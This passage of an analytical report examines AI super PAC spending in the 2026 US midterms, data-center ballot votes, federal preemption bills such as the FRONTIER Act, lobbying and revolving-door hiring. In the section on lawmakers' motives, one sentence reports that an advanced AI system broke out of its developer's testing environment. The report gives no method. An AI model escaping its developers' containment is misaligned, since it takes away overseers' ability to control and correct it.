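| Gabe Evans (R) | Colorado 8th | Public First, against | $600,000 | Lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
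| Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener (D) | Ohio 7th, Pennsylvania 7th and California 11th | Public First, for | About $2 million at most, in all | Won |

Leading the Future spent more to support Graham than to support any other general-election candidate. Some of the money came from Building the Future, a super PAC that the network created late in the campaign to support candidates friendly to data centers. It began running ads in mid-October. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Published totals for the network's support of Graham range from $3.2 million to $5.2 million, partly because they are from different dates. The lowest, which Gage takes from Transformer's tracker, may also leave out Building the Future's spending.

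Buckhout's loss differs from the other two. Gage lists her among the network's general-election bets, but White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the network spent its $509,000 in her primary. She won the nomination, so the spending achieved its aim at that stage. In the general election, the AI money in her race came from the other side, with Guardrails Alliance spending $612,000 against her. That leaves Leading the Future with only two clear losses in competitive general elections, which is a small sample.

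Gage reports that the Democrats Public First backed won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, including Alex Mealer in Texas, who isn't in the table. She doesn't list Celeste Maloy of Utah or Kevin Hern, who ran for the Senate in Oklahoma, although the network had spent a combined $1.8 million supporting them by late October.

Public First spent very little on the Democrats who won. Its Democratic super PAC spent $18.5 million, including about $15 million to support Bores and $1.6 million to support Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. That left about $2 million for everyone else.

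Public First did worse than its rival, Leading the Future, when results are weighted by money. Its super PACs spent about $26 million, at least $18 million of it supporting four candidates who lost: Bores, De La Cruz, Marques and Singer. Leading the Future lost $6.3 million, or 17 percent of its spending, on Graham, Flint and Buckhout, though lost primaries would add to that. This measure also counts the $8.2 million Leading the Future spent against Bores as a success, even though the winner of that primary shared most of his views on AI.

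Both sides described their results less modestly. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reports, and Brad Carson said "We showed our might." Leading the Future said it was committed to several election cycles and that 2028 would be the real test.

### Florida's 25th District

Florida's 25th is the only seat in the table where the two networks backed opposing nominees, but the race differed from the Manhattan primary. Besides supporting Singer, Public First spent $740,000 against Daniel Franzese, another Republican, according to Citation Needed. Supporting one Republican and opposing another makes sense only in a primary, so the network was probably trying to choose the Republican nominee.

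Public First could not have spent much on Singer at the end. Its Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values, had spent $7.4 million by late October and $7.9 million by early December, a difference of only about $500,000 across all its races. Leading the Future spent less on Moskowitz than on any of its eight most expensive targets, so it spent under $986,000 on him. The networks supported different candidates for the seat, but they probably spent most of their money at different stages of the contest.

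### The primaries

AI money was most likely to change a result in the primaries, because in a safe district the primary decides who goes to Congress. Most of the money went to primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on them.

The PACs' win rate in primaries, like their win rate in November, makes them look more successful than they were. An election-night snapshot in White's *Election results* covers 88 seats where crypto or AI super PACs had spent money in primaries or runoffs. The PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent. But only 72 percent of the money went to the winning side, because the PACs spent most where they were least sure of winning.

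Some of the primary money backed candidates who were already very likely to win. Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, spent more than $700,000 supporting Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary in which he led by 15 to 20 points. In Louisiana, the network's Republican arm spent $1.2 million on Julia Letlow's Senate campaign, and the incumbent, Bill Cassidy, lost the Republican primary. It is hard to credit the AI industry with that defeat, since Cassidy had voted to convict President Trump at his 2021 impeachment trial.

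AI money is more likely to have helped decide the Democratic primary in Colorado's 8th District, where Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel. He won the primary and then unseated Evans. It is unknown whether he would have won the primary without this help, but nearly $1 million buys a lot of advertising in a House primary.

### Why the totals differ

Gage, using Transformer's tracker, puts spending by AI super PACs at $72.3 million as of November 6. White's total is $79 million as of November 3. Late spending can't explain the difference, because the higher total is the earlier one.

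Gage's total is probably lower than White's because it includes only $27.9 million from the industry's side. According to PaidForPolitics, Leading the Future alone had spent about $36 million by November 11, including the same $27.9 million in support of candidates. The remainder is almost exactly the $8.2 million that the network spent against Bores, so Gage's figure seems to leave out the attack ads. Adding them would bring Gage's total to $80.5 million, close to White's.

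By White's count, $50.2 million of the $79 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. Roughly half of the Democratic share went into the Manhattan primary, where every candidate was a Democrat, so the split may make AI money look more Democratic than it was.

Both totals cover only independent expenditures in federal races. A total of $110 million must include something more, such as state races, issue ads, or money that groups raised but didn't spend. Public First's own figure, $63 million, is more than twice what its super PACs reported to the FEC. It may include the nonprofit's issue ads and public education, but federal reports don't cover most of that spending, so outsiders can't check the figure.

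The reports that super PACs had to file by December 3 shouldn't change the spending totals much, because the committees had already reported their independent expenditures within a day or two of making them. The new filings are more useful for identifying late donors and leftover cash. Stan reported just after the election that Leading the Future had a little over $20 million left. Citation Needed's tracker shows no cash for either Leading the Future or Public First, probably because the data is missing.

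If Stan's figure is right, the network raised about $81 million, spent $38 million supporting or opposing federal candidates, and kept $20 million. That leaves about $23 million for everything else, which would include the network's nonprofit, state races and overhead.

### The Democratic wave

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the size of their victory makes any effect of AI money hard to see. Gage reports that they flipped more than 40 House seats. The morning after the election, Hashim wrote that they might end up with 56 senators and that the election was by some measures the party's best since Watergate (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). Franzen reports that they won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for the AI industry*, 2026).

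In the table of bets, every Democrat won and every Republican except Ricketts lost, so party alone predicts 11 of the 12 results. Ricketts faced an independent, and Fairshake spent $13.5 million against that opponent, about 50 times what Public First had spent on Ricketts in the primary. In Alabama, Marques lost even though the state had redrawn the district to favor Republicans.

So Public First's success with Democrats and failure with Republicans is weak evidence of the quality of its ads or its choice of candidates. Because it supported allies in both parties, it was bound to lose some races in a year that favored Democrats, and the split would probably have been reversed in a strong Republican year. The same applies to Leading the Future, whose losing candidates in competitive races were all Republicans.

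The two groups that attack politicians friendly to the AI industry have the most impressive record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's targets in the general election. Gage, who reports these results, warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the wave.

The count has other limitations. It includes Ohio senator Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him, so it covers ten politicians, nine of them Republicans. It also leaves out the primaries, where Guardrails Alliance supported Bores, who lost.

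Two Republicans on neither group's target list, Representatives Zach Nunn of Iowa and Mike Lawler of New York, also lost. Both were in close races and had received direct contributions from AI companies and executives, Citation Needed reports. Two examples prove little. A fair test would compare the targets with similar Republicans in similar districts to see whether the targets lost more ground since the previous election.

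Jimmy Gomez, the Los Angeles congressman whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, is the one target whose defeat is hard to attribute to the wave, because he is a Democrat. His loss is the group's best evidence that its attacks work, though many other things could have decided a single race.

Husted's defeat in Ohio is stronger evidence that heavy spending can fail than that a smaller amount changed the result. Crypto super PACs spent $64 million to help him, and he still lost to Sherrod Brown. Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on Husted's race and the Kansas Senate race combined. If $64 million couldn't win Husted the race, it seems unlikely that a small fraction of that sum caused his defeat.

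### What campaign advertising usually achieves

Experiments are a better guide than win rates to what political advertising can do. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, including nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacted randomly chosen voters by mail, by phone or at the door, and left others alone. Because the choice was random, any difference in how the two groups later planned to vote was probably due to the contact.

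Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact and ads had, on average, about zero effect on which candidate voters chose in general elections. Contact early in a campaign sometimes changed people's minds, but the change faded before Election Day. The effects were clearer in primaries and ballot measures. In a general election, most people know which party they prefer, and an ad rarely changes their vote. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't choose by party and new information influences them more.

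The study doesn't fully answer the question for super PACs, which spend heavily on television and online ads. Most of the experiments tested more personal kinds of contact, and there was little evidence on television. Small effects are also compatible with an average of zero, and they could decide a very close race.

Still, the finding fits what happened in 2026. American Mission's $590,000 for Flint would come to about $2 per voter if 300,000 people voted, and those voters were also hearing from the candidates and the parties. There is little reason to think that sum changed many votes, or that Public First's $600,000 against Evans did in Colorado. Most of the networks' general-election candidates would probably have had the same result without the money.

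The research offers more evidence that money matters in primaries. If AI super PACs changed who holds any seat in the new Congress, they most likely did so by deciding a primary whose winner also won in November. Rutinel and Micah Lasher, who beat Bores by only four points, are plausible examples. Elsewhere the networks may have changed the nominee without changing who took the seat. Public First helped Marques win his primary and Leading the Future helped Buckhout win hers, but Democrats won both districts.

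### What voters said about AI

The issue of AI could have changed votes even if the super PACs' ads did not. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent of respondents said AI and data centers were crucial to their choice or a major influence on it. That is a high share for an issue that hardly featured in the previous midterms.

But a voter can call many things a major factor, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people cited other issues, including the cost of living, government corruption and the war with Iran, than cited AI. Although they write for the Center for AI Safety, which favors stronger safeguards, they call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

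In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, voters could name any issue as the most important in deciding their vote, and fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This is compatible with the exit poll result because the exit poll asked people directly how much the subject mattered, while the Times poll left them to think of it themselves. Together, the polls suggest that many voters cared about AI but almost none considered it the most important issue.

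The exit poll asked about AI and data centers together, so a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about catastrophic risk would have given the same answer. The answers also don't show which candidate the issue favored, because a voter who wanted more data centers for the jobs could have called it crucial too.

Before the election, AI safety groups insisted that AI would sway votes. Industry groups replied that people didn't dislike AI enough for that, and that the safety groups were preparing to claim victories they hadn't earned. Hashim and colleagues took a position between the two, which seems right. AI ranks below the cost of living as an issue, so it hardly matters when a candidate has a secure lead, but it could decide a close race.

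### The data center votes

The clearest result came from local ballot measures on data centers, the large computing sites that AI depends on. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures, almost 20 of which were in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Gage counts measures in ten states, while *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that mentions nine.

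The measures varied. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, added a data center ban to the city charter. In Perry, Ohio, voters set financial and operating conditions for large companies that seek tax breaks. Other places adopted temporary moratoriums.

These votes are better evidence about public opinion than the races for Congress, because voters decided on data centers directly and could say no without rejecting a party or a candidate. The wave might have helped a little by bringing more Democrats to the polls, but it can hardly explain 40 of the 41 results.

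However, the 41 places are not a representative sample of the country. These measures usually reach the ballot because residents are already angry about a project, and several of the 2026 measures were responses to specific projects. Towns that welcomed a data center had no reason to vote on it. The results show that opponents nearly always won where they were organized enough to force a vote.

Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis that Semafor cited. The AI super PACs didn't spend money on most of those races, since they spent on only 68 House and Senate seats. Andrews's nickname for Graham was part of this trend and may have made Leading the Future's support a liability. The result can't confirm that, because Republicans were also losing in many places where nobody had given them such a nickname.

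The data center votes also don't settle the two networks' dispute over AI law, because a resident of Perry can vote against a data center over its noise or electricity demand without having any opinion on the RAISE Act.

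## Has the money changed AI law?

Campaign money can shape the law without changing who wins an election, if it changes what the winners do in office. The best test so far is preemption, in which federal law would override the states' AI laws. It is the change in federal law that the AI industry has paid most to promote. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed it, despite two attempts in 2025, an executive order and a series of bills. The bills changed considerably over time, mostly in the direction that safety groups wanted.

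### Four routes from money to law

Donors can try to elect legislators who already agree with them, frighten those who don't, gain a hearing from whoever holds office, or supply legislators with draft legislation and expertise. Electing allies probably achieved little in 2026, since most of the candidates the networks backed in November would have had the same result without the money. Even a donor who does change a result gains only one vote out of 535 in Congress.

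The evidence on access is better. In an earlier experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All of the members had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only a randomly chosen third of the offices. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) reports that the legislator or chief of staff attended a meeting in 12.5 percent of the offices told to expect donors, compared with 2.4 percent of the others. These percentages represent only about eight and three offices, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed anyone's mind.

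Money seems to matter much less for votes. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and congressional voting in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In roughly three quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes against the donors' interests. In their own analysis, a legislator's party, beliefs and voters explained nearly all of the differences in voting. Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so a simple comparison of contributions and votes overstates the effect of the money.

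That research applies only partly to AI super PACs. It covered capped gifts to candidates and recorded votes, years before the courts allowed super PACs. A donor may have more influence earlier, when a committee chooses the wording of a bill or decides not to take it up. Most of the fight over preemption has taken place at that stage.

Fear is the hardest route to study because a successful threat requires no spending and leaves no record. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan, 2013) models an interest group that can threaten to fund a candidate's opponent unless the candidate complies, so visible contributions understate the group's influence. Fairshake's reserve works the same way. But the model also makes claims of influence through fear difficult to refute, since a small amount of visible spending could mean either a successful threat or no influence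 at all.

Interest groups can affect a law most directly by supplying drafts and expertise. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already share their aims, by doing research and writing that a small staff has no time for. State legislatures have even smaller staffs. In *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills over eight years that were copied almost entirely from interest groups' models, and more than 2,100 of them became law.

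### Two defeats and an executive order

The main federal proposals differ in how much of the states' power they would remove.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Provision in the budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcing most of them | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Provision for the defense bill | Broad federal override | Republican leaders left it out |
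| December 11, 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits and funding pressure | States kept passing AI laws |
| June 4, 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft | Three-year ban on laws about developing AI models | Sponsors narrowed it |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Ban on state rules about catastrophic risk in three areas | Still in committee in September |
| November 19, 2026 | SAFE AI Act, an outline | States may set stricter rules | Sponsors were still writing the bill |

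Both 2025 attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI laws, while Anthropic opposed the proposed ten-year ban on such laws. The 99–1 Senate vote to remove the ban makes it look less popular than it was, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed it, voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Neither super PAC network existed at the time, so Public First's money did not contribute to the industry's worst defeat on preemption.

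By the second attempt, Leading the Future was running its $10 million campaign for a national framework. Supporters hoped to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Several prominent Republicans objected, including governors who wanted to keep their own AI laws, and the party's leaders gave up in early December. This was only one campaign, by a network that was a few months old, but its failure is still some evidence because it had a known budget and a single goal.

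President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. He threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had those laws. He also asked White House advisers, including David Sacks, to draft a preemption law that would spare state rules on child safety. An executive order like this can't void a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois followed with its own frontier safety law, SB 315.

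The order gave the industry part of what Congress had refused. Sacks is a more likely reason than campaign money, since he was already in the White House and wanted the same thing, and Leading the Future had irritated the administration by supporting Democrats.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the first detailed bipartisan bill to combine preemption with duties for developers. The 269-page draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use AI. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's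 office said in a document that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

OpenAI had published its own blueprint two days earlier, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. It proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The resemblance to "federalized" may mean that OpenAI influenced Obernolte and Trahan, but they had been working on their long-expected draft for some time, so OpenAI may instead have known what was coming and shaped its proposal to fit.

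American Bazaar (2026) reported that the following week Anthropic repeated its condition for preemption, a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, and asked for independent safety tests of the most powerful models. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House wanted preemption but had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. A bill would therefore need strong requirements to keep the safety groups' support, but the president might then refuse to sign it.

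Brad Carson of Public First called preemption a "generational mistake", speaking as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a separate advocacy group. ARI had launched ads in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Carson objected that the draft would turn the protections in existing state laws into a limit that no state could exceed. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but opposed passing it, and recommended narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

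### How the FRONTIER Act changed the bargain

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchasing, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The ban also targets existing laws, which the summary names as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

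In return, the largest developers would face heavier duties than California or New York now imposes.

| Who would be covered | Main added duties |
|---|---|
| Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly outside audit |
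| Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Give a government-licensed verifier continuing access to assess their risk controls |

The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months. The verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. That standard could be strict or lenient, depending on how the verifier estimates the benefits. A verifier that found an imminent danger would have to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time after a full finding. A developer that defied the order could pay up to $10 million per violation per day.

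These changes won over some critics, including Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. ARI was less satisfied and kept pressing for further amendments in its response, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

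Trahan's retreat on preemption is the closest thing to an example of paid pressure changing a federal AI bill. A group led by a super PAC organizer advertised against preemption in Trahan's home state, and within two months the preemption clause was much narrower. But consumer groups, lawyers and state officials had also objected to the clause, and a sponsor who needs Democratic votes would have had reason to narrow it even without the ads. If the ads contributed, they helped the side that wanted stricter rules.

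Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the bill's six sponsors, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for the improvements. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but stressed that it had to be able to pass and be signed. Both comments appear in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Subramanyam's remark points to the president's veto, a cause of compromise unrelated to donors.

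The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was still pending in September. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 expires and would have to be reintroduced.

### The autumn bills

In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating a narrower safety bill with Cruz and the Republican leader, John Thune. AI labs and advocacy groups were already commenting on the text in September, before the public could read it, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Groups with staff in Washington could therefore ask for changes before ordinary voters could. Safety groups had this access too, so the advantage went to organized interests in general, not just the industry.

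OpenAI's Chris Lehane urged Congress to choose "meaningful action over policy perfection" and to act before it adjourned. A week later, ARI and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked the Senate for binding standards written by the government rather than by companies (ARI, 2026). They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to have the right to go further than Congress. OpenAI and the coalition both wanted a federal law, but a quick compromise would probably not meet the coalition's conditions.

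Preemption also lacked support on the right. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Conservatives like Roy who defend states' rights have opposed preemption, the industry's main request, without help from AI safety PACs.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October is an example of a company supplying the text of a law. Hashim points out that the bill would have overridden the states' frontier laws and given the Commerce Department no power to decide what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could have tightened its rules. Purser objected that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time".

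On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a bill that, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would let states set stricter rules of their own. Their Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). New York's legislators, for example, dropped outside audits from the RAISE Act, and if they wanted to restore them, the SAFE AI Act would allow it but the FRONTIER Act would not.

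Public First's Republican super PAC spent $1 million that year to support Maloy, a Utah Republican who now sponsors a bill that matches the network's position on state laws. The network looked for candidates who already agreed with it, and Maloy had once worked for Chris Stewart, its Republican co-founder, whom she succeeded in the House. She might well have sponsored the bill without the super PAC's help, and the money may have been a reward for her views or a way to keep her in office.

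### The contest for Senate leader

After the Democratic victory in November, AI became an issue in the party's leadership race. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the rivals for majority leader, asking each for a "day-one plan" on AI. In the letter, he also proposed a select committee on AI and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that make themselves more capable without human control (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up safeguards quickly.

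Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen responded with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee, mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, and liability for the harm their products cause. He also wants to strengthen export controls, which Anthropic supports, and to examine how the AI sector finances itself, which AI companies have little reason to welcome.

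Neither committee would change the law by itself. But two senators competing for the same job would be unlikely to propose tougher AI rules if they thought the industry's money made the subject too politically risky. Hickenlooper justified his proposals by saying that Democrats have two years before the presidential election to show they can deliver on "affordability, accountability, and AI safety". On December 7, Smith (2026) predicted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms would not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

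### What the companies spend on lobbying

AI developers' federal lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending roughly $3 million in 2025, compared with about $26 million for Meta, which also lobbies on social media, privacy and competition. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that wants less industry influence in government.

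The group also reports that Anthropic paid outside lobbying firms $1.54 million and OpenAI paid them $660,000. Adding these payments to the totals would probably count them twice, because a company's own report normally includes what it pays outside firms.

Anthropic outspent OpenAI by more than half while opposing the kind of preemption that OpenAI sought. But it may not have outspent the supporters of preemption as a whole, who include much larger companies and several trade associations. Some of Anthropic's spending also went toward other issues, including chip exports and a dispute with the Pentagon, and lobbying reports don't break spending down by subject.

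### Money in the states

Most binding American AI law comes from the states, so campaign money might have more effect there. AI companies and groups had put more than $20 million, most of it from Meta and Google, into state races by August 2026, according to a Tech Oversight Project count reported by Jenkins. The two companies created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for the state's legislative races. Leading the Future endorsed 18 Republican legislative candidates in eight states and spent $800,000 on Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor of Kansas. As in the federal races, most of the ads didn't mention AI.

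Florida shows how hard it can be to tell what such money buys. Both networks supported Byron Donalds, the Republican frontrunner for governor, and Leading the Future pledged $5 million to the effort. A spokesman for the group said that AI policy belonged at the federal level and that handling it piecemeal in the states would be "very difficult". Donalds meanwhile announced a federal bill to regulate data centers and seemed open to state regulation of AI, signaling support for Governor Ron DeSantis's "AI bill of rights", which had failed in the legislature that year.

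The most likely reason to support Donalds anyway is access. A governor signs or vetoes state AI bills, and a donor who helps the favorite can expect a hearing even if the favorite disagrees. On that reading, Leading the Future spent $5 million seeking the same advantage that Kalla and Broockman measured for donors who gave far less. But Donalds had no need to choose between the two sides while both were helping him.

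Anthropic has also courted state officials. On May 6 it gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association, the Revolving Door Project reports. Attorneys general enforce state AI laws, and those who opted in would help enforce the FRONTIER Act.

Campaign money is a poor explanation for why state AI laws fit what the industry wants. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the strictest state bills on frontier AI have stalled, while milder ones that resemble companies' existing practices have become law. In California, SB 1047 was vetoed before either network existed, and SB 53 required the kind of safety framework that leading developers already had. When lawmakers base a law on existing practices, companies can set its terms without giving politicians anything.

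Organized lobbying may have had more effect on child safety law. Chamber of Progress and TechNet, trade groups that count OpenAI as a partner, opposed AB 1064, a California bill to keep children away from chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. The Revolving Door Project attributes the veto to the industry's opposition, but Newsom said the bill was so broad that it might bar minors from chatbots altogether. The trade groups had made similar complaints, so they may have persuaded him, though he may have agreed with them from the start.

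### What lawmakers say changed their minds

In public statements on the bills, legislators have said little to suggest that fear of super PACs is shaping AI law, though a legislator who was influenced might eventually admit it, perhaps after retiring. None of the six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act mentioned campaign spending when they introduced it. Alex Bores warned that the attacks on him would deter other politicians, but he was predicting what they would do, and he was trying to win an election. After his defeat he told Jenkins that AI, unlike crypto, "animates donors and voters alike", which suggests that he no longer thought the industry could scare politicians off the subject.

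This silence is weak evidence, because a politician who dropped a bill out of fear would have reason to give another explanation. Bills that nobody introduced also don't appear in legislative records. A better test would compare legislators whom Leading the Future could plausibly threaten, such as those with competitive primaries, with similar legislators in safe seats. It would check whether the first group avoided AI bills after the attack on Bores began.

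Lawmakers openly attribute their positions on AI law to events. In July, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, explained her support for the FRONTIER Act by citing an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The Senate negotiations became more urgent in September after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. People close to the talks said his resignation was a large part of the motivation, according to LaCasse (2026). Politicians would rather cite public safety than donors, but the timing supports their explanations. Interest in binding federal rules rose sharply over the summer, after most of the super PAC money had already gone into the primaries.

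## What do companies gain by hiring former officials?

AI companies pay lobbyists to talk to officials, and they also hire former officials. The movement of people in both directions between government and the companies it regulates or buys from is known as the revolving door. Former Biden administration officials now work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and investors in AI companies have helped run technology policy for President Trump. There is good evidence that a connection to a powerful politician is worth a lot of money to a lobbyist, but much less evidence about what AI companies have gained from the former officials they hired.

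### What a former official brings

One benefit is knowledge of how the government buys things. Before an agency can use a chatbot, someone has to find the money in a budget, satisfy the security reviewers and write a contract. A former official who has done that work can tell a company which office to approach and what that office will require. Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Pentagon official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security, leads Anthropic's work with civilian agencies, according to the Revolving Door Project.

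Former officials also have contacts who will return their calls, and they know who really makes a decision. A company that doesn't want to employ a former official can instead hire a lobbying firm with similar connections, as Anthropic did with Ballard Partners, which has links to Trump.

A prominent hire can also signal goodwill toward a party. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board on February 13, 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026) reports. The day before, the company had announced its first gift to Public First Action. Such signals can fail. Fox News reported that Anthropic's Democratic hires drew attention during its dispute with the Pentagon, although it had also hired Republicans.

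The revolving door may also affect officials who are still in office. A regulator who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to antagonize one. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* (2019) cites two studies that found the prospect of industry jobs had led regulators to support the industry while in office. The incentive can also work the other way. Companies pay more for people who understand complicated rules, so a regulator who wants an industry job has a reason to make rules complicated.

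### What the law forbids

Federal law restricts what former executive branch officials may do for a new employer, but it mostly lets them take the job. The Congressional Research Service summarizes the main rules.

| Who | What they may not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Any former employee | Represent someone before the government on a specific case or contract they worked on personally and substantially | Life |
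| Any former employee | Do the same on specific matters that were under their official responsibility | Two years |
| Senior officials | Contact their old department to influence it on someone's behalf | One year |
| Very senior officials | Do the same, or lobby high-ranking officials anywhere in the executive branch | Two years |
| Officials who worked on certain trade or treaty negotiations | Help others with those negotiations | One year |

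These rules limit former officials' contact with the government, but they don't stop them from advising a new employer. A former Pentagon official can generally join an AI company the day after leaving and tell its sales staff whom to call and what to say, as long as someone else makes the call. The lifetime ban covers only specific matters, such as a particular contract or lawsuit, so it wouldn't ordinarily stop an official who wrote a general AI policy from lobbying on that policy later.

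Presidents have often added stricter rules by making appointees sign an ethics pledge. Trump's first pledge barred appointees from lobbying their old agencies for five years, though he revoked it hours before leaving office in 2021. Biden's pledge set the period at two years. Trump rescinded that one on his first day back in office and hasn't replaced it, according to *Former Trump Officials Are Lobbying the Agencies They Just Left* (Shaw, 2026).

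Shaw found several people in lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026 who had left the administration only months earlier. Sean Cooksey, for example, chaired the FEC during the 2024 election and then became counsel to Vice President JD Vance. He left in February 2026 for the lobbying firm BGR, where his clients include the memory-chip maker SanDisk. BGR reported lobbying the White House Office, among other places, for SanDisk.

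Shaw says all these moves were legal because there was no pledge. The statute still bans some senior appointees for one year, so the lack of a pledge matters most for appointees too junior for that ban and for more senior ones in their second year out of government.

Trump also dropped a rule from his first term against appointing lobbyists to agencies they had recently lobbied. The White House told the Washington Examiner that former lobbyists must file public financial disclosures and that ethics officials screen these for conflicts (*The lobbying swamp is alive and well in Trump’s second term*).

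### The price of a connection

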